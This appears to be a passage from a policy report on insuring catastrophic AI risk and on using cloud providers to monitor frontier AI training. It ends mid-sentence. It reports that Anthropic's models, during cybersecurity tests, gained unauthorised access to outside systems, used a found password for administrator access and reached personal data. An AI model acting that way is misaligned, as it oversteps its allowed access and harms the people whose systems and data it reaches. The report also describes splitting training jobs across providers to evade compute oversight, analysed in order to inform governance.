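Even if AIUC's plan succeeds, insurers will probably still not cover the worst accidents that AI could cause. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's prospectus gives two possible reasons, a lack of expertise and a lack of capacity, meaning the money to pay claims. Insurers can gain expertise by hiring engineers, as ANI did for nuclear plants, but that doesn't increase their capacity.

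### What makes a risk uninsurable

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, and AI has no record of catastrophes. Waiting wouldn't help much. If the yearly chance of a disaster were either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, an insurer still couldn't tell which after 50 years without one, because a disaster-free record is at least 95% likely either way. Yet the expected cost is ten times as high if the chance is 1 in 1,000.

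Insurers also need their clients' losses to be mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops against fire for $300,000 each, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year. About ten will burn, costing the insurer $3 million, and more than 20 fires would be very unusual. If the insurer covers the same shops against the failure of an AI model they all use, with the same 1-in-1,000 chance and the same loss per shop, the average cost is still $3 million a year. But in 999 years out of 1,000 nobody claims, and in the other year all 10,000 shops claim and the insurer owes $3 billion.

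The largest losses may also exceed the capital available. Suppose an AI accident that does $1 trillion of damage has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The average loss is $1 billion a year, which the big developers could afford between them. But an insurer covering the whole loss needs access to the full $1 trillion, because the accident could happen in the first year. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium comes to about $51 billion a year.

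The real price might be lower, because an insurer can use the same capital to back several unrelated risks, such as hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. But US property and liability insurers together have held only a little over $1 trillion of capital in recent years, and that capital also backs insurance on the country's houses and cars.

Semafor suggested in October 2025 that insurers could use cyber insurance as a model for covering AI. That may work for everyday AI losses, but cyber insurers adapted partly by narrowing their cover, and doing the same for AI would leave more catastrophic losses uninsured.

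### Who gains from preventing a $10 trillion loss

Suppose an insurer sells $1 billion of cover to a developer whose model could do $10 trillion of damage. The insurer would pay for one ten-thousandth of the loss, so its financial incentive to prevent the accident is also one ten-thousandth of the public's. In the table below, the developer is worth $200 billion, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance of the accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

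| | Largest possible loss | Expected yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| **The public** | $10 trillion | $5 billion |
| **The developer** | $200 billion | $100 million |
| **The insurer** | $1 billion | $500,000 |

If the precaution costs $150 million a year, its value to the public is more than 30 times its price, but neither the developer nor the insurer has a financial reason to pay for it.

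No company could pay the damages from a $10 trillion accident, so the developer is judgment-proof. Bankruptcy limits its loss much as the policy limits the insurer's.

Victims might not even get all of the $200 billion. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $750 billion in computing commitments, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on its other agreements. After a disaster, suppliers and lenders would probably claim the same money as the victims.

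Insurers have good reason to prevent accidents small enough for them to pay for, and some of the same precautions also help prevent catastrophes. Better protection against hackers, for example, might prevent a small data leak as well as the theft of a dangerous model. But research into whether a model is deceiving its developer might prevent few everyday claims, so an insurer would have little reason to demand it.

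Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to sue or to pay damages. Developers have a personal reason to avoid it, but the threat of a later lawsuit doesn't strengthen that reason. The law could make developers pay for the risk of extinction only by collecting the money beforehand.

### Nuclear-style liability

Trout proposed in 2024 that the law treat catastrophes caused by frontier models roughly as it treats nuclear accidents. Liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. It would also be exclusive to the developer and limited to a fixed amount, which the developer would have to insure.

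Each part makes the risk easier to insure. Under exclusive liability, one policy can cover an accident that might otherwise produce lawsuits against the developer, its cloud company and the airline using its model. With liability limited, the insurer knows the most it could lose. Because insurance is required, a developer that finds its insurer too demanding can't go without cover, though it could still look for a more lenient insurer.

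In a post for LawAI, a legal research group, Trout compares insuring frontier AI developers to insuring houses against fire. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door. That protection brings its owner no financial benefit, but it saves money for an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood. Similarly, an insurer that covered several frontier developers would benefit from safety research that all of them could use, and might pay for some of it.

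The limit brings back the problem in the table. With a $20 billion limit, the insurer would lose no more from a $10 trillion accident than from a $20 billion one. A higher limit would give the insurer more reason to care about larger accidents, but fewer insurers could afford to offer the cover.

Exclusive liability would also free cloud companies and chipmakers from paying for a developer's accidents, which would remove one of their few financial reasons to police developers.

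None of the five principles for legislation in Amodei's November 2026 essay is a liability rule or an insurance requirement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI's ability to improve itself, and pacing the frontier. Sellers (2026), though, told the insurance trade in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic's position on liability may matter most to insurers.

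Auditors and evaluators could still help insurers by giving them better information about their clients. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. This could leave room for states to adopt stricter liability, which is mostly a matter of state law in the US.

### A scheme in three tiers

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would spread the losses over three tiers:

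1. Frontier developers must buy private liability insurance.
2. A pool run by the industry pays for losses that recur but aren't catastrophic.
3. The federal government reinsures the very largest losses.

Stetler draws on US precedents including nuclear power, terrorism, crops and floods, and presents the scheme as an alternative to licensing. Officials would set the eligibility criteria for cover and could change them as AI developed. If developers couldn't legally operate without the insurance, those criteria would in effect become safety rules.

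The pool might encourage developers to watch one another, as NEIL's members have reason to do. But the government would be paying for the accidents that matter most, so much would depend on how much it charged and how strictly it chose its clients. Federal flood insurance is a discouraging precedent. Congress kept premiums for many risky houses far below the expected cost of claims, and some owners rebuilt in the same place again and again. In 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt. AI companies could probably lobby for low premiums at least as effectively as homeowners did.

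### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a proposal by Reti and Weil, would raise the money from investors instead. Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds for natural disasters. For AI, a bond would work like this:

1. A developer sets up a separate legal entity, and investors buy bonds from it.
2. The entity keeps the investors' money in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly return called a coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
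4. If a disaster meets the conditions in the contract, the entity uses the money to pay for the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

The money is there from the start, so the victims' payment doesn't depend on whether the developer is still solvent.

To reward safety, the coupon would include a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's precautions. Developers would have to disclose measures of their risks and accept outside audits. No such index exists yet, although several organisations already test models for dangerous abilities.

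The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is new and uncertain, they would want extra compensation of four to six times that amount, bringing the coupon to 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. With legal mandates and more confident investors, the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

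At this size, the bonds would do little to change a developer's behaviour. Suppose each of the five developers had $100 million of the $500 million in bonds. A developer whose better safety score cut its coupon from 14% to 10% would save $4 million a year, or $40 million a year if the market grew to $5 billion. Both savings are far less than the $500 million that a safety condition cost in this report's earlier example. Bonds worth $5 billion would also cover only 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss.

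Deciding what should trigger a payout is also hard. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be quick but might not match the harm. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold, though careful developers would then share the cost of careless ones' accidents. The proposal suggests combining these triggers, for example by setting money aside after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms who is liable.

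Investors may also dislike AI catastrophe bonds because they could lose money on the bonds and on their shares at the same time. Hurricanes don't usually bring down the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of AI companies' shares, which many investors own. They could hedge by betting against technology stocks. AI Frontiers argues that if the bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, that would suggest AI is riskier than developers and regulators had assumed. It might also just mean that investors didn't understand the contract.

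### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued that courts should make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk. The court would add punitive damages to the compensation for the actual harm.

Suppose a careless release has a 1-in-10 chance of a minor accident costing $10 million, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million. If courts add $1 billion to the damages for every minor accident of this kind, the developer expects to pay an extra $100 million for each careless release. This gives it the right incentive before the release, even though it could never pay for the disaster itself. The same approach can work for extinction risks, because the developer pays after a minor accident, when people are still alive to collect damages.

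Anthropic's prospectus describes an incident that might count as a near-catastrophe. According to Mills, four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, then changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own, so a court might well decide that the incident never came close to catastrophe.

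That judgement would be the approach's weak point. If the chance of disaster in the example were 1 in a million, the right addition would be $10 million, not $1 billion, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between rival experts. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. An addition of $1 billion would be 100 times the compensation, though courts can consider harm that might have happened.

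The threat of punitive damages would fall mainly on developers, not insurers. California, for instance, doesn't let insurers pay punitive damages, so a policy there wouldn't give the insurer a stake in preventing them. Some dangerous models might also cause a large accident without causing a small one first.

### Government-run loss scenarios

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to help make up for the missing loss history. Their model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the September 11 attacks. Each year, the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers estimate what they would owe. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. Insurers estimated losses of more than $240 billion for an earlier scenario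 involving attacks on nuclear plants.

Most insurers that sell the relevant policies have had to take part since 2017. By one estimate, more than 700 companies took part that year, compared with 57 in a similar exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. In an AI version, insurers might estimate what they would owe if a widely used model shut down hospital computers across the country. The results could show that thousands of clients depended on the same model.

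But the exercise would estimate the size of a loss and not its probability, and an insurer needs both to set a premium. Insurers also couldn't use it to identify which developers were careful. Critics worry that AI disasters are too varied and too large for this kind of exercise, and that one disaster could set off others.

Carpenter and colleagues reply that AI would often cause familiar kinds of damage, such as a power cut or an epidemic, and that insurers already know how to estimate the cost of these. They add that in 2001 people thought terrorism was uninsurable. That comparison makes private insurers look somewhat more capable than they were, since the government promised to pay for most of the damage from a very large attack. The exercise costs little enough to be worth trying, but it would do more to prepare insurers to act than to motivate them.

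### What a federal backstop does to incentives

The terrorism programme is also the most obvious model for a federal backstop, a government promise to pay for losses above a certain level. Insurers in the programme must offer terrorism cover to businesses. After an attack, each insurer pays its claims up to a deductible. Above the deductible, the government pays most of the losses and the insurer pays a share. If total losses stay below a threshold, the Treasury must recover much or all of what it paid through surcharges on later commercial insurance.

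Whether a government backstop would make insurers care less about losses than they do now depends on what they would cover without it. The usual objection is that they will stop caring about losses the government pays for. Suppose a similar scheme for AI let an insurer sell a developer $10 billion of cover, with the insurer paying the first $500 million of losses and 20% of the rest. In a $10 billion accident, the insurer would pay $2.4 billion and the government $7.6 billion.

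The backstop cuts the potential loss by more than three-quarters for an insurer that would otherwise have covered the whole $10 billion. But it more than doubles the potential loss for one that would otherwise have sold only $1 billion of cover, which gives that insurer more reason to inspect its client. AI insurers today are much closer to the second position, so a backstop with a large deductible could strengthen their incentive to inspect clients.

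The developer's incentives could still get worse. It would have $10 billion of cover, but its premium might reflect only the $2.4 billion that the insurer could lose. Unless the insurer was good at spotting carelessness, the developer would have less to fear from an accident and would receive a subsidy that helped it grow. The terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance for the government's promise, and its surcharges would fall on businesses that had nothing to do with the attack. An AI scheme that copied this would make unrelated businesses pay for a developer's mistakes.

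A government could instead charge each developer in advance according to its risk. Trout also proposed this in 2024, with compulsory government cover for losses that private insurers can't handle and fees based on surveys of experts, including those who work for the developers. Suppose a careful developer had a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss and a careless one had a 1-in-1,000 chance. Yearly fees equal to their expected losses would be $100 million and $1 billion. The $900 million difference is more than the $500 million a developer gained by cutting corners in the first payoff table, so careful work would become more profitable.

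The government wouldn't need $1 trillion in reserve to charge these fees, and it could include the risk of extinction in them because developers would pay in advance. But the fees would depend on guesses about probability, and developers would have a strong interest in lobbying for low estimates. Charging the fees would also make the government the main enforcer. Private insurers could inspect developers and cover the first few billion dollars of losses, but they couldn't make a developer pay for damage beyond what the insurer or the developer could afford.

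## Cloud providers as checkpoints for AI training

Cloud providers have more direct power over AI developers than insurers do, because they can turn off the machines developers rent. In 2023 and 2024, researchers proposed that governments have providers check who was training large models and cut off anyone who broke the rules. The US has since imposed something similar on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, but not on American developers. Providers can see roughly how much computing a customer does, but very little about whether the resulting model is safe.

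### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Banks have to verify their clients' identities and report suspicious payments, a practice known as "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require the same of cloud providers. The scheme would apply only to customers using more than a set amount of computing power. Providers would verify who those customers were, keep records and report any who fit the government's description of a high-risk customer. The government could also order providers to deny customers access.

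Controls through cloud providers were appealing partly because they were precise. A provider can end a customer's access at any time, whereas the US can't easily get a chip back once an exporter has shipped it.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expanded this into four roles:

- **Securing:** the provider protects models and data from thieves.
- **Keeping records:** it stores information on who used how much computing power, which investigators could consult after an accident.
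- **Verifying:** it checks that customers are who they claim to be and are doing what they declared.
- **Enforcing:** it limits or ends access for customers that break the rules.

Suppose a developer wants to rent 20,000 chips from a cloud provider for three months. Before switching them on, the provider asks for proof that the developer has told the government about the training run, if the law requires that. During the run, the provider compares what the chips are doing with the developer's declared plan. If the developer said it would train several small models but the chips all seem to be working on one large model, the provider asks for an explanation. It can then slow the job, stop it or report the developer.

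In this example the provider applies a government's rule, but Heim and colleagues also suggested providers could put safety conditions in their own terms of service. They judged record keeping and account suspension highly feasible with existing tools. They were less confident about security, because ordinary precautions stop opportunistic thieves but probably not a government's hackers.

### What became of the US rule

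President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted part of the idea. In January 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft rule requiring US cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers. Providers would also have to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, giving details such as the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses. The draft didn't cover American customers.

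President Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. The revocation didn't remove the draft rule's whole legal basis, because the draft also rested on an order from Trump's first term. But *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) still described the rule as a draft that autumn.

US policymakers then turned to China, where companies barred from buying advanced American chips could instead rent them in a Malaysian data centre. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to such remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Another bill, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of its sponsors told IANS, in *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), that the bill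 would give companies the "legal clarity" to do so.

Commerce went further in November with an interim rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Overseas data centres with advanced US chips now need a licence to supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based there, so data centres have to check who owns their customers. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

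This is a know-your-customer rule with a serious penalty, since a data centre that ignores it may be unable to buy more US chips. It applies to every overseas data centre that uses those chips, so a customer turned away by one can't just go to another. But the data centre only has to find out where a customer's parent company is based, not whether the customer tests its models for safety. The rule also doesn't require this check for an American developer renting machines in Texas.

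### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues based their account of what providers know on privacy policies and on interviews with six providers.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Name, address, payment details, login location** | Yes | Often |
| **Number and type of chips, hours of use** | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| **Electricity use and traffic between machines** | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but this probably slows the work |
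| **How hard each chip is working** | Some providers collect it | Partly, but this probably slows the work |
| **Code and training data** | No | It is already hidden |

Training a large model produces a recognisable pattern of computer activity. Thousands of chips run at a fairly constant load for weeks and exchange data with one another in a regular way, with little traffic to the outside internet. Heim and colleagues cite software that used records of chip activity to tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. However, the researchers who tested it had run most of the recorded jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than in a commercial data centre.

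Even a 5% error rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections. If a provider screened 1,000 large jobs and only 10 were frontier training runs, it would wrongly flag about 50 customers and correctly flag nine or ten. It would have to question everyone it flagged before reporting anyone.

Encryption hides the contents of customers' work from cloud providers. Lu explains that Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep their own encryption keys. Both companies, along with Google, also offer "confidential computing", which shields data from the provider's own staff even while the chips are processing it. Contracts also limit access. Amazon promises not to look at customers' content without their consent unless the law requires it, and Microsoft denies its staff access by default.

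A provider can tell that a developer is training something big, but not whether the model is dangerous or whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised. The most practical solution is probably for the provider to require a certificate from an outside auditor before starting the job, though its check would then be only as reliable as the audit. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let developers prove which tests they ran without revealing anything else, but this needs more technical work.

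### Counting operations

Governments have often decided which AI models to regulate by the number of calculations, or operations, used to train them. The Biden order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California's 2025 AI safety law uses the same figure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk.

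To estimate the total, a provider multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they actually reach, and the time in seconds. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so they average 40% of their top speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is:

**20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations**

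This is below the 10^26 threshold, which the developer would reach after about 145 days.

The provider's bill shows the number of chips and the hours, but not the 40% utilization. From the bill alone, the provider can calculate only the maximum computation the customer could have done, about 1.6 × 10^26 operations at full speed. Billing records can therefore show that a small customer stayed below the threshold, but for a customer near it, the provider also needs to know how much of the chips' capacity was used. Even then, the customer might have divided the total among several models.

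### When frontier models fall below the threshold

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would have fallen below a 10^26 threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier, the company's chief science officer disclosed on December 4 (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic's comment that many "used considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

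A provider that applied the old threshold would have missed most of these models. With a threshold of 10^25, it would catch the developer in the example after about two weeks, but it would also catch many more customers whose models are far from the frontier. Egan and Heim expected governments to keep revising the threshold as training became more efficient. That is difficult if governments don't know how efficient training has become, and Kaplan says public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

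backslashN calls this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. That seems right for finding unknown developers, but less so for controlling the known ones. Amazon doesn't need to count operations to find out that Anthropic is a frontier developer. A provider could apply its safety condition to particular companies by name, or to any customer spending more than $1 billion a year. Frontier developers also need large amounts of computing for experiments and for serving customers, so a small final training run doesn't make them small customers.

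Some developers are now discussing a different measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan sees drawbacks, including that loss doesn't capture what a model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning. Cloud providers would also have a smaller role, because they can count chips and hours but can't calculate loss without access to the model, which the developer keeps private.

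### Splitting a job between providers

A developer that wanted to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations without attracting attention could divide the job among four providers. Each would see only 3 × 10^25, well below the threshold. Bank customers do the same when they break a large payment into smaller ones to avoid a report.

The easiest way is to use the providers one after another. The developer trains the model for a few weeks, saves it, copies it to the next provider and carries on. Using all four at once is harder, because the machines have to exchange results constantly over slower connections. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs needed chips in one place. However, Google had already trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, though it owned all of them and the network between them.

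Heim and colleagues propose that every provider report in the same format, so that somebody can add up the totals. A government agency is the obvious candidate to do this. Competing providers that exchanged customer data directly might violate antitrust law, and Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on what providers could share.

Splitting the job would be awkward for a well-known developer, which would have to sign four large contracts without anyone noticing. But if the safety condition is private rather than legal, the developer may be able to avoid it by taking the whole job to a provider that doesn't impose it, or by using its own data centres. Heim and colleagues wanted their scheme to cover companies' internal computing for this reason, and only a law could require that.

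### What providers' terms require

Cloud providers already have acceptable-use policies, but the ones Lu describes address harmful uses rather than model safety. Amazon's policy bans illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, and encouraging "violence, terrorism, or other serious harm". Google's policy bans illegal activity, spreading viruses, and using its services for any "unlawful or invasive purpose".

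Neither of these lists of banned uses requires a developer to test a model before releasing it. A developer could train a model that was good at designing biological weapons and skip every safety test without obviously breaking the terms until somebody misused it. Amazon and Microsoft have separate rules for the AI services they run themselves, but those mostly concern what customers do with a finished model. Large developers can also negotiate contracts that differ from the standard terms, as SpaceX's stated right to take computing power back from Anthropic suggests.

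Providers have a commercial reason not to ask for more. Renting out 20,000 chips for 90 days at $3 per chip per hour brings in about $130 million, and a provider that insisted on a safety audit might lose that business to a competitor.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft withdrew services from an important customer in September 2025. The case concerned surveillance, not AI safety, but it gives some idea of how a provider finds and punishes a breach of its terms.

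Journalists detected a breach of Microsoft's terms, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. In May, after employees protested about the company's work for the Israeli military, Microsoft had announced that internal and external reviews found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza.

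After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. They examined Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, but not the data of its customer, the Israeli defence ministry. The records supported parts of the story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

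On September 25, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services the unit used. It continued its other work for the ministry, such as cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in August and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

Microsoft acted within about seven weeks after somebody else found the problem, and gave up some revenue. But the suspension apparently did little to stop the surveillance, because the unit had time to move its data. A frontier developer would find it harder to replace tens of thousands of scarce chips than the unit did to replace storage. The provider would find a breach just as hard to notice, though, and a skipped safety test is less likely to leave traces in the accounts than the surveillance was.

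### Privacy and the Fourth Amendment

If providers can't see enough, the government could order them to look more closely. The main legal objection in the US rests on the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't bind private companies, so a provider enforcing its own terms can inspect whatever its contract allows. But if the government orders the inspection, a court may treat the provider as the government's agent and apply the amendment to the search.

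Lu looks for guidance in cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires internet companies to report such images if they find them, but not to search for them. In 2020 an appeals court decided that Google wasn't the government's agent when it scanned customers' files, because no law required the scan. In 2021 another court accepted Facebook's statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for monitoring its platform.

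By the same reasoning, Commerce's 2024 draft would probably not have turned cloud providers into government agents, because it required them to report only what they already knew. A law that made them search training data would be harder to defend. Providers apparently don't search it now, and they promise customers that they won't.

Supporters of monitoring reply that most of it wouldn't go that far. Heim and colleagues would monitor a small number of large companies, not individuals, and would rely mainly on data that providers already collect. Lu accepts that the law probably allows the government to demand usage figures. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial.

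Encrypted data is more contentious. Lu compares it to a locked briefcase, whose owner can reasonably expect privacy, and argues that the same protection should extend to the cloud. Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, has argued that encryption alone can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy. Courts haven't settled the question for data in the cloud.

Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption software would violate the First Amendment, because code is a form of speech. This objection seems weaker, since companies routinely write software to comply with regulations. It also wouldn't apply to a rule that only required providers to count chips and hours.

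Developers have a more practical worry that detailed records of how the chips behave could expose trade secrets by revealing something about how they train their models. Some cloud providers also own rival labs. A provider that inspected models under its own terms would avoid the constitutional problem, but it would have to drop the confidentiality promises that help it attract customers, while its competitors kept theirs.

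## SpaceX's stated right to take computing power back from Anthropic

In May 2026 Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX could take rented computing power back from Anthropic if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. This is probably the most direct safety condition that a cloud provider has publicly announced for a frontier developer, but there is no public evidence that it's in the contract. SpaceX does have a documented right to end the lease from early 2027 without giving a reason. That right gives SpaceX a lot of leverage over Anthropic, but it isn't tied to safety.

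### A lease between rivals

SpaceX owns xAI, whose Grok chatbot competes with Anthropic's Claude. In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic". On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of capacity.

Both companies had good reasons for the deal. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that Anthropic had planned for its usage and revenue to grow tenfold in a year, but they were growing at an 80-fold annual rate. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and had a data centre with more capacity than Grok's users needed. It had also struggled with delays and mismatched chips when connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to Constantin (2026), *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*.

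Musk explained on X why he had changed his mind. He wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff the week before, asking what they did to make Claude good for humanity, and was impressed. He also wrote that SpaceX would rent computing power to AI companies that took the right steps, but reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". The programmer Simon Willison quotes both posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) and remarks that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm.

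### What the companies filed and what Musk posted

According to the prospectus SpaceX published on May 20, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a discount for the first two months, and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the three-year total in its title. The lease already covered more than Colossus 1, since the passage Willison quotes from the prospectus also mentions Colossus 2, the newer data centre where SpaceX trains Grok.

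About a week later Musk described a much shorter deal of 180 days, with 90 days' notice on either side. He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and that if computing power became very scarce, SpaceX "might need it back at some point". He also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treats this as contradicting the reading that the deal runs for three years.

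The two versions may describe the same contract. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article comparing the two companies' filings, points out that SpaceX added a condition in its final prospectus of June 12: notice could only be given after the first three months. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk may have been giving the earliest date on which a three-year agreement could end.

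Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contract. SpaceX replied that it didn't have to, because its business didn't substantially depend on the deal. It said the chips "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left, and that either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. SpaceX did not file the contract, so outsiders can't check whether it contains a harm condition.

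The lease has grown since then. In its October 26 prospectus, Anthropic put the SpaceX agreements at up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. The fee rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so the earliest exits would be around April and May.

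SpaceX has enlarged the deal despite Musk's public criticism of Claude, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes. In November Musk said that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts, according to the German article *Musk* (Seyfferth, 2026). That is roughly 30 times the capacity of Colossus 1.

| Term | Public source |
|---|---|
| **Monthly fee and an end date in 2029** | Both companies' prospectuses |
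| **Exit on 90 days' notice after an initial period** | Both companies' prospectuses |
| **SpaceX may take chips back if it runs short** | Musk's posts, though the right to give notice would allow it |
| **A "reasonable off-ramp" for Anthropic** | Musk's posts |
| **SpaceX may take chips back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity** | Musk's posts |

Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that the harm condition wasn't in the press release and that it's unclear whether the contract contains it. The terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the two prospectuses don't include it either. If the condition isn't in the contract, SpaceX would probably breach the lease by cutting Anthropic off before the notice periods allow. Under most commercial contracts, the written document is the whole agreement, so a post on X wouldn't add a condition to it.

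### Harm to humanity, as judged by a competitor

Musk deserves some credit for questioning Anthropic's staff before agreeing to the lease. But even if the contract contains the condition as he worded it, a week of meetings in the spring reveals little about a model that Anthropic trains in the autumn.

It is unclear what would break the condition. SpaceX could treat the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests as harm to humanity or as a testing mistake, depending on how strictly it reads the condition. Musk's wording also covers only harm that an AI actually does, so Anthropic could skip every safety test it has promised and still comply until its AI caused harm.

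SpaceX, like any cloud provider, would also have trouble spotting a breach, and Musk didn't mention audits, inspections or a duty to report accidents. SpaceX would probably learn of a problem from journalists, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military unit.

The decision would then fall to a competitor. Cutting Anthropic off would slow one of Grok's strongest rivals and free several hundred thousand chips, so even an honest decision would look self-interested. Musk has promised not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). But if he changed his mind, Anthropic's only independent recourse would be to sue.

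Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg in May that the deal had an 80% chance of surviving two years. He attributed the other 20% to Musk's history of changing his mind, and said "it's more just about who's running the provision" than about its wording.

From early 2027 SpaceX can leave for any reason with 90 days' notice, so the harm condition would only let it skip the notice period. SpaceX could threaten to leave over safety concerns, but it could equally leave because it wanted the chips for Grok or had found a customer willing to pay more.

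### What Anthropic would lose

The SpaceX lease costs $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's amended prospectus, that the company has committed $895 billion in total to computing and infrastructure. A year's rent is about 4% of that total, which understates SpaceX's importance because the total covers commitments that run for up to 20 years, many of them for capacity that suppliers haven't built yet.

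Current spending is a better guide. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX received $5.0 billion that quarter from its largest customer, which it doesn't name but Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. If Bloomberg is right, about half of Anthropic's spending on computing went to SpaceX. SpaceX probably supplied a smaller share of Anthropic's computing power, since Anthropic says short-term capacity costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

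These figures allow a rough estimate of L, the loss that gives a third party its leverage:

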